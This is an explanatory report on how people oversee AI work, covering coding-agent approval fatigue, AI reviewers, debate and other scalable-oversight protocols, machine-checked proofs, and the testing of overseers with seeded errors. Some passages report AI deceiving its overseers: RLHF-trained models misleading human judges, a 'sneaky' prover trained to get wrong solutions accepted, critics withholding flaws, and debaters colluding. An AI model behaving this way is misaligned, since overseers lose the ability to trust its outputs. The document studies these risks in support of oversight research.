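An agent also takes actions while it writes code, and these can do damage that a review of the code would not reveal. For example, a command might delete a database without changing the program. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

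This is the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw in its testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity also considers it a core weakness of approving actions one by one. It adds that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit the problem by tiring reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

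Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on Bainbridge's account of plant operators. An agent produces plans, commands and code faster than its user can follow, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts give the user less practice at analysing code, which makes the next problem harder to spot. The user also has a reason to approve the agent's work, because they want the task finished.

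They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train or evaluate agents on how often users approve the agents' work, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later agents would then produce more of these, and users would scrutinise them even less.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. There is good evidence that people approve too readily and that AI can interfere with learning. There is much less evidence that supervising agents makes experienced programmers worse at their job, and the feedback loop is a prediction. But employers have reason to follow the paper's advice even if the harm to programmers' skills isn't lasting, because tired reviewers miss errors.

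Besides cognitive forcing, Mitchell and colleagues recommend scheduled breaks, regular work without AI, planted errors to reveal when attention is slipping, and a separate reviewer who gains nothing from approval.

### Handing part of the review to machines

People could hand more of this work to machines, since automated tests don't get tired and a second AI can read every line. Mitchell and colleagues recommend machine checks for properties that don't require judgement, but they argue that better tools can't make up for an overseer who is exhausted or unqualified, and that explanations may only increase misplaced trust.

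AI reviewers are cheap and improving. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on old code changes containing bugs that people later confirmed. An early model caught 47.7% of the bugs, and newer ones do much better but still miss more than 20%. The reviewers did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of work. These figures exclude bugs that nobody has found yet.

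Shen and colleagues set a harder task, since all of their wrong changes had already passed the benchmark's tests. They had three Claude models each review 55 wrong changes and 35 correct ones at three levels of effort. More effort helped, but even the best combination of model and effort accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, given the doubtful requirements. One of the paper's authors runs a project that uses AI reviewers to screen code, so the finding that none of these models reliably blocks wrong changes goes against that author's interest.

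A review by the largest model costs about nine cents, so it is well worth using as a first filter. But a team can't calculate the chance that a bug escapes all checks by multiplying the miss rates of the AI author's tests, the AI reviewer and the human, because those misses may not be independent. A second model may overlook leap days for the same reason as the first, and a person may look less carefully at a change that has already passed the tests and the AI review. It is safest to have machines run tests and search for familiar bugs, while people decide what the software should do and look into cases that nobody specified.

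### Four rules for human reviewers

Teams that want people to keep a useful role have several practical rules to choose from:

| Rule | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep changes small | Reading the whole change in the time available | More approvals, and so more fatigue |
| Require the author to explain every line | Independent justification | The explanation may come from the AI |
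| Have people write the specification and key tests | Checking | People can forget the same cases as the AI |
| Rebuild critical parts without the AI | Reproduction | Slow, and only as good as the choice of parts |

Keeping each change small is the easiest practice to adopt, and several of Oertel and colleagues' participants already ask the AI for less code at a time. If the changes are too small, though, a reviewer could face a hundred trivial approvals a day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before anyone reviews it. For example, a reviewer could check the renewal function and its tests together, rather than each command the agent ran while writing them.

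A reviewer can ask a human author why a line is there, but as *Agentic process evidence* points out, an agent's session ends and leaves no colleague to question. Reviewers already seem to ask less about agents' code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that comments about understanding make up 31% of reviewers' feedback on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Requiring the developer who submits the change to explain it gives the reviewer someone to ask. The questions should be ones that the AI's own comments don't answer, such as what happens to a customer who joins on 29 February.

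Specifications written by people probably offer the most protection for the time they take. Writing them forces someone to settle the unstated requirements, and reviewers can then avoid judging AI-written assertions, which participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study did badly. The writer should know both the business and the code, because a programmer can't tell from the code alone when a subscription that starts on leap day should renew.

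That leaves full reconstruction for code where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, such as code that decides who can read medical records. The renewal function doesn't qualify, since a crash would affect few customers and the company could fix it the same day. For the medical records code, a second developer could write their own version from the specification without seeing the AI's, and the team could run both on thousands of inputs and investigate every difference in the results. This takes much longer than reading the AI's version, but it gives the developer some of the regular practice without AI that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

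## Supervising AI on tasks no overseer could do

A second developer can rewrite the medical records code only if the job is within a developer's ability. If an AI surpasses every available person at a task, then by definition none of them can reproduce its work, even with a longer deadline or access to a specialist. Some mathematicians and computer scientists were already in this position in late 2026.

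Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot do or judge unaided. These methods still rely on human judgement. They use AI to break a question the overseer can't answer into smaller ones the overseer can, so their value depends on how well people answer the smaller questions and how strongly those answers support an answer to the original one.

### Splitting the task and criticising the answer

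One approach is "factored cognition", in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that people can each solve in a manageable time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares it with other proposals. Suppose a company needs to know whether 2,000 pages of contracts allow a supplier to raise its prices. It could divide the pages into 200 batches of ten, have an AI list the price clauses in each batch, and have people check the lists against the pages.

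Someone must still judge whether each list is right and whether the lists together answer the question. The second judgement is harder, because a definition on page 40 might change what "price" means on page 1,700, and nobody who checks only one batch would notice. Even if each of the 200 lists has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 13%.

Another approach does not divide the task but has an AI criticise the answer. The overseer then judges whether each reported flaw is real, which is often much easier than finding it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist.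 People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

An overseer can check the flaws a critic lists, but has nothing to check when the critic lists none. The critic may have missed a flaw, or detected one without reporting it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) presents evidence that models can have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques.

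### Debate before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AIs criticise each other:

1. A person asks a question, and the two AIs give different answers.
2. The AIs take turns making short statements in support of their own answer or against the other.
3. The person reads the exchange and decides which AI won.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

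The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose an AI reports the total of 1,024 invoices to an auditor who has no time to add them up, and a second AI disputes the total. The first AI must give a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the auditor checks that the two subtotals add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the second AI points to it. The first AI then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single invoice, which the auditor can read.

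The auditor has done ten additions and read one invoice. If they get each of these 11 steps right 99% of the time, they get all of them right about 90% of the time. An auditor who read all 1,024 invoices with the same error rate would almost certainly misread some.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to show how far this can go in principle. They modelled the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. What such a judge can decide depends on the help it gets:

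| What the judge does | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|
| Answers the question alone | P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Checks a proposed solution | NP, the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time |
| Judges a debate with polynomially many steps | PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes |

P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, as it can check a number's factors by multiplying them. PSPACE contains both and probably much more, including perfect play in a version of the board game Go with a limit on the number of moves. Nobody could check from a list of moves that Black can force a win, because Black needs a reply to everything White might do. But if one debater plays Black and the other plays White, and both play perfectly,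 the judge only has to see who wins. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur estimating which of two professionals is better by watching them play.

The theorem is about optimal play, and finding the best moves could take the debaters an astronomical amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) dealt with part of this problem through debates that favor the side with the correct answer even when that side has limited computing time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is about how much of the transcript the judge has to look at. For any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the number of places to look can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size, as it does with the invoices. A thousand invoices would take about 10 rounds, and a million would take about 20.

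None of these results shows that a person is a good judge. The program in the theorem follows its rules every time and can't be swayed by a confident tone. An auditor can be sure what an invoice says, but a debate about whether to start a research programme might end in a claim on which sensible people disagree.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In a debate, even a perfect judge may be unable to tell which side is right if the honest debater can't find the mistake in the opponent's argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. One example is a debate about whether a very large number is prime.

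Suppose the number is the product of two huge primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the honest AI knows that the number is composite. The dishonest AI says it is prime. It divides all the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of those 100 claims is false, but the honest AI can't tell which without locating a factor, and that may be far too hard for either AI. If it has to pick a range, it will probably pick one where the claim is true and lose.

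*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to pick out the flawed claim. One AI, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller claims as before. Another, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

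In the example, if exactly one range contains a factor and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. These estimates imply that about one of the claims is false, so the argument as a whole fails. To gain from a challenge, the prover would have to know which claim is false. If it can't work that out either, it gets no advantage from hiding the flaw.

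The protocol requires the correct answer to have a stable supporting argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly. A proof with 1,000 essential steps isn't stable if the estimator can only call each step 99.9% likely, because the chance that every step holds is then about 37%. The judge also understands less of what happened than the auditor in the invoice debate, who ended up with an invoice. In the prime number debate, the judge never sees a factor and rejects the claim based on how well the estimates held up.

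### Training an AI to write answers that people can check

Prover-verifier games are meant to make the answer itself easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. They rewarded it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They repeated this over several rounds so that the verifier learned from the wrong solutions it had accepted.

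The researchers then gave solutions to people with little time to check them. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the training had used only a small model as the checker. Training only for correct answers tended to make solutions harder to follow. But the more legible model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, so an organisation may have to accept a less capable model to get work that people can check.

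People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process produced clearer explanations from one model and more convincing errors from another. A reader can't tell from a clear solution which kind of training produced it, and here still has to judge the whole solution unaided.

### Experiments with people as judges

These methods are hard to test on tasks that nobody can do, because nobody knows whether the resulting answers are right. Researchers avoid this problem with "sandwiching". They choose a task on which the AI is better than the participants but worse than experts, let the participants work with the AI, and check the results against the experts' answers.

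*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) tested the simplest version of this kind of supervision. Participants answered hard exam questions and questions about texts too long to read in the time allowed, and they could chat with an AI they knew was unreliable. They scored roughly ten percentage points higher than the AI alone, and they beat people without the AI by a wider margin. The result was encouraging for its time, but participants could often catch a mistake by asking the AI to explain itself, and later models make fewer mistakes of that kind.

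Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about short stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The two AI debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine.

| Judge | Without a debate | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
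| People | 60% | 88% |
| A weaker AI | 48% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, which supports the idea that the truth is easier to argue for. However, the judges lacked information rather than ability. Any of them could have answered the questions by reading the story, and the genuine quotations gave them parts of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate made the judges more accurate than answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. The second situation is closer to supervising an AI that is simply more capable.

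In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge AI answers without an opponent to challenge those answers. They first trained the AIs in a standard way, by rewarding answers likely to win human approval, and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the AIs better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to approve wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming problems. Some of the AI-written programs were wrong but passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

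No researcher had instructed these AIs to deceive anyone, but in training, an answer that looked right earned the same approval as one that was right. Debate should help because the opposing AI gains by pointing out when an answer merely looks right, but only if the judge can then see the difference.

### How far experts agree on research proposals

Some AI companies want AI to take over part of the research on making AI safe, which would require someone to judge its ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI judges research ideas, and also how often experienced researchers agree about them.

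Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to predict attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each set of three proposals, spending about 18 minutes on a set. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about 12 minutes and could revise their scores.

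Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Choosing at random would produce agreement half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
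| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not help. Agreement was clear only among the judgements that researchers still felt strongly about afterwards, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

The researchers may have had some skill despite their low agreement. If one proposal in each pair really was better and the researchers' errors were independent, two people who were each right 62% of the time would agree in 53% of cases, and two who were each right 80% of the time would agree in 68%. The proposals also all came from one model, so they may have been harder to tell apart than a mix of good and bad human proposals. But there may not have been a better proposal in every pair, since two sensible researchers may want different things from a project.

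For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experts would agree on 77% of these. The best AI, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the other models tested were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The AIs did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to.

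Any method that ends in a small human judgement has a serious problem if people can't make that judgement reliably. The invoice debate works because the auditor can read an invoice. But if a debate about two research plans depends on which problem is more important, and experts agree on such questions little more often than chance, the judge's ruling adds little, however good the debaters are. Splitting the question further helps only if people can judge some of the pieces reliably, such as whether an earlier paper tried the idea.

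### An algorithm that people made their own

Mathematics is at the other extreme, because people who disagree about a proof can usually settle it by going through the proof. A few of the AI results of 2026 were even easy to check. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample, short enough to fit in a single social media post, to a famous conjecture about when certain functions are reversible. A mathematician can confirm that the function meets the conjecture's condition, then check that two different points give the same output, which means the function can't be reversed.

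Most proofs are much longer than that. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If three towns could be joined by roads costing 3, 4 and 5 million, it would be the first two roads. The algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree for any network in time proportional to the network's size, without making random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this "a huge open problem for decades".

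Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to an AI, GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

The algorithm's answer for one network is easy to check. For every road left out, someone can look at the route between the same two towns along the chosen roads and confirm that no road on it costs more than the one left out. But the paper's result covers every possible network, and no number of correct answers could establish that without a proof.

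Khanna, Putterman and Song did not reproduce the result, since they saw the AI's argument first. Strictly, they didn't justify it independently either, because they took the reasons from the AI. But they were in a much better position than the analysts in the coin-flip experiment, whose agent could argue equally well for the opposite method. No AI can produce valid proofs both that the algorithm works and that it doesn't, unless mathematics is inconsistent. So if someone has checked every step of the proof, it matters much less where the reasons came from.

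Simplifying a proof is also better evidence of understanding than approving it. Someone who shortens a proof has to know which parts are essential and can't just repeat what the AI wrote. The shorter proof then gives the next reader less to check.

### A disproof that a computer checked

In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture stated that any space that can be continuously stretched and bent into the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases or sudden changes of direction in the correspondence.

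A correspondence can be continuous in both directions without being smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) gives the example of the function y = x³. It is smooth, and it has a continuous inverse, the cube root. But the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero, so the inverse isn't smooth there. One such failure isn't enough to disprove the conjecture, because every possible correspondence between the new space and the ordinary sphere has to fail. Mathematicians prove this kind of result with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly. If it differs, no smooth correspondence exists.

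OpenAI published two arguments that use different invariants, but its proof of the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, follows only one of them. The other argument builds on work by the mathematician Kim Morrison and two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) regrets that this second argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and adds that this is how mathematics works in late 2026. Morrison has started writing a Lean proof of it and invites people to use their AIs to help.

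The joke describes a real change. A few years earlier, most mathematicians would have believed an argument once specialists had read and understood it, but now a computer can confirm a result before any specialist has understood it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some of them with Lean proofs. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of them. One proved a conjecture that Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help", and asked an AI to collect the key claims scattered through the text.

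Moshkovitz could still compare what the AI told her with the paper and with what she knew of the field. A less expert reader might have to accept the AI's summary, and their understanding would then depend on the AI. The theorem would not be in doubt, because the Lean proof establishes it.

### What people must understand when a computer checks the proof

Lean spares people from checking most of a proof's steps, but they still have to check that the final statement means what they think it means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of someone who writes a complicated formula, names it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and proves it, even though the formula may not state the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could even redefine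 the whole numbers so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 327,902 lines in the files that came with the Lean proof of OpenAI's result. A reader who only wants to know whether the conjecture is false can skip nearly all of them, but needs to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, which OpenAI adapted from Lean's public mathematics library. If those are right, a strange definition in the middle of the proof can't change what the theorem means.

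Reading the statement still takes mathematical knowledge. According to Go Check Yourself, the version of the conjecture that OpenAI's theorem refutes covers every smooth four-dimensional space that is "homotopy equivalent" to the sphere, a looser kind of match that allows squashing as well as stretching. The conjecture is usually stated for spaces that match the sphere continuously. The two versions are equivalent because Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that in four dimensions the looser match implies the stricter one. A reader who didn't know this might wonder whether OpenAI had refuted a broader claim that was easier to refute.

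The formal statement also doesn't require the space to be compact, which roughly means finite in extent and with no missing edges. Leaving out a condition like this could allow a trivial counterexample, but here it makes no difference because a four-dimensional space that isn't compact can't be homotopy equivalent to the sphere. Lean would also have accepted a proof of a badly worded conjecture, so the wording has to be checked by a person who knows these facts or knows whom to ask.

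People must also trust the checking software. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to cheat. It recommends that someone write the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then checks that the AI has proved that statement using only permitted assumptions, and can run the proof through several independently written checkers. A false proof would then get through only if bugs affected all of them. Writing the statement separately resembles writing software tests before reading an AI's code, except that a proof covers every case.

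Lean can't show that a theorem is interesting or explain why it is true, and it checks only what someone has formalised. OpenAI's papers also state that there are infinitely many of these unusual spheres, but the Lean theorem doesn't cover that result, so anyone who needs it has to rely on the papers. Researchers can combine machine checking with Khanna, Putterman and Song's approach. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related network problem, acknowledges AI help with some proofs and the writing, and comes with Lean files for its shortest-path results.

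### Reconstructing the steps or trusting the procedure

There are two ways to interpret this. On the first, scalable oversight extends the test of independent reconstructability. Mathematicians also check a long proof one step at a time, and they could have judged each step without help. Likewise, the auditor in the invoice debate could have read any invoice or done any of the additions, and could briefly explain to a client why ten rounds are enough.

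On the second view, these methods replace the test with trust in a procedure. The auditor read only one invoice and accepts the total because an opponent with the skill and motive to find a mistake didn't find one. If someone deleted everything the AIs wrote, the auditor would have a single invoice and no reason to believe any particular total. The auditor's confidence depends on the two debaters being about equally capable, training having rewarded each for exposing the other, and the two not cooperating against the judge.

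The first description fits Khanna, Putterman and Song, who checked the whole argument. It also fits a split task if people check every part and how the parts combine. The second fits debate better, and it mostly fits machine-checked proof, since hardly anyone follows the steps. Trusting a procedure can be reasonable, but some procedures deserve more trust than others. An AI's persuasiveness has no effect on Lean's checkers, and anyone can run the same proof through another checker. Wen and colleagues found that human judges can become more lenient when an AI gets more persuasive. The evidence for debate also comes from questions whose answers somebody already knew, and nobody can run the same experiment on questions that no expert can answer.

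Whichever view is right, the test still applies to the part of the work that the method leaves to a person. The auditor must be able to read an invoice, and the mathematician must be able to tell whether a formal statement expresses the conjecture, without taking an AI's word for it. An organisation that adopts one of these methods should find out whether its staff can make those smaller judgements alone, at the speed the job requires. For an AI-written research plan, it may find that they can't, or that no two agree. A debate wouldn't fix this, and the plan contains no theorem for Lean to check. The organisation could still try the plan on a small scale, if a failure would do little harm and be easy to notice.

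## How to measure it

An organisation can assess its overseers with a checklist or a test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, treat these as opposite ends of a range. A checklist takes little effort, but confirming that staff have had training on automation bias doesn't show whether they catch errors. A test can show this, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not hold for another workplace or a new version of the AI.

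The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for the EU's own institutions, includes items that an institution can't tick without running a test. These include measuring how many errors operators detect and how often they override the system, testing operators' decisions without the system, and planting simulated anomalies. The checklist also suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%. It is meant for self-assessment rather than as proof of compliance, and sets no pass marks.

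Suppose a benefits office receives 2,000 claims a month. An AI recommends approving or refusing each one, and one of ten officers spends about 15 minutes on the file and decides.

### Blind decisions on a random sample

The most direct test of reproduction is to take a random sample of claims, remove everything the AI wrote, have officers decide the claims, and compare their decisions with the correct decisions.

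The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already does something similar. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, caseworkers reviewing claims get a random mix of high- and low-risk cases and don't see the algorithm's risk scores. For a model that flags possible fraud in requests for benefit advances, the DWP also compares caseworkers' decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on a random sample. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that the model is about three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than the random sample. This figure measures the model's performance, not the caseworkers', but an office that keeps such a sample has much of what it needs to test reproduction.

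Someone has to establish which decisions are right. Two senior officers, also working without the AI, could decide each claim separately. The office could then count only the claims on which they agree, because the others may have no single right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that this problem is worse for fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

An office that skips this step might simply compare its officers with the AI, but raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose an officer and the AI each approve 90 of 100 claims, and agree on 90. Two people who each approved 90% at random would already agree on about 82, because both would approve 81 and both would refuse one. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

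κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the officer and the AI both approve 85 claims and both refuse five, so the officer would have approved half of the ten claims the AI refused. Kappa doesn't show which of them was right.

Since refusals are rare, the office should sample them separately from approvals. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager focused on candidates with a "green" score and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. A sample of mostly green candidates would have made this manager look careful.

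Blind decisions can't show what officers do when they can see the AI's recommendation. Auditing their ordinary work would show this only slowly, because if the AI is wrong about 5% of claims, a sample of 200 would include only about ten of its errors.

### Seeded errors

The office can get more errors to measure by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. For example, it could plant a recommendation to refuse a claim that meets every condition.

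If officers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, their catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases luck matters a lot. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. For a proportion p of n cases, it is

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + k²/n)

where k is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 14 of 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the officers might miss half of all errors or only one in seven. For 70 of 100, it narrows to about 60% to 78%. Ten officers who each see ten seeded errors can therefore provide a useful figure for the office, but not for any one of them. Even the office's figure is less certain than the formula suggests, because it treats the 100 results as independent and each officer has habits that affect all ten of theirs.

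An officer who rejects everything catches every error, so the office also needs the false override rate. It can measure this by including recommendations that it knows are right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, with inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signals. It separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they reject anything. The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

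d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Three officers with very different records can have the same sensitivity:

| Officer | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to reject | 40% | 1% | 2.1 |
| In between | 70% | 6% | 2.1 |
| Quick to reject | 85% | 15% | 2.1 |

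If the first officer misses too many errors, telling them to reject recommendations more readily may be enough. An officer with a low d′ needs training, more time or better information. Someone who rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often has a d′ of 0. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions in the study by Kaufman and colleagues would score about 0.6. The formula assumes that an officer's suspicions follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, and it becomes unstable when either rate is close to 0% or 100%.

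### Test images in airport baggage screening

Airports have long used seeded errors to test screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots each item. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

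The images are also meant to improve screeners' performance. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and real bombs almost never do. The images make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback. So if a benefits office plants errors for a month and then stops, it can't assume that its officers will keep catching the same share of errors.

At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the test images. But 51 of them rated a sample of 600 images and judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a bomb at an odd angle, or a gun on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on test images also do better on a certification test.

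Undercover tests in the United States produced a much worse result. In 2015, security screeners failed to stop weapons or explosives in 95% of attempts by government teams to smuggle them through, according to a report cited by Good Morning America. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different countries and an undercover tester has to get past a whole checkpoint instead of one X-ray operator. But a good score on test images doesn't guarantee that screeners will stop people who are trying to get weapons through.

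Who runs the test also matters. US airports used to run their own undercover tests of screeners, and in 2015 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, according to GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), an audit for Congress. The TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports the auditors contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

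If a manager at a benefits office plants errors and word gets round, officers may check claims more carefully than usual. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants who had been warned about AI errors later said they had detected some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been warned. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a warning makes people look harder. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing scientific judgement with planted errors, includes a comparison between neutral conditions and an announced audit. The office could make the same comparison by telling half of its officers that this month's claims include test cases. Otherwise, officers should know that tests happen but not when.

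The most realistic errors to plant are ones the AI has made before, such as a refusal that was overturned on appeal. Because somebody noticed those errors, they may be easier to catch than the ones nobody has found. A useful complement, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for companies that use AI in research, is to record what kind of human review each AI output received and then track the defects found later, how serious they are and how long they took to find. In a benefits office, this would still miss wrongful refusals that nobody appealed.

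Planted mistakes can also hurt people. If an officer accepts a false recommendation to refuse a real claim, someone may be unable to pay the rent. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only when this affects neither individuals nor operators' performance. The office can avoid affecting individuals by using closed claims with new names and dates, and making sure its software never acts on them.

### When reviewers know that an AI made the recommendation

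The stated source of a planted error can change the result. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 Greek teachers each review one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI, and measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

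| Suggested mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance for harsh marks by 0.3 points, or 22%. Teachers were therefore more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand if they thought an AI had given it. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

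Any of these teachers could have counted the correct answers, so the experiment nearly isolates cases where people can reproduce a decision but don't. However, much of the distance was there even when the suggestion came from a colleague, and no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers may have disagreed with this mechanical way of marking. Goulas and colleagues also note that real grading is more ambiguous and is done under time pressure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) more broadly criticizes most experiments on oversight for using artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

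The benefits office should present its planted errors to officers as the AI's recommendations, in the same form as real ones. It should plant both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and report the results for each separately.

### Recommendations that vary at random

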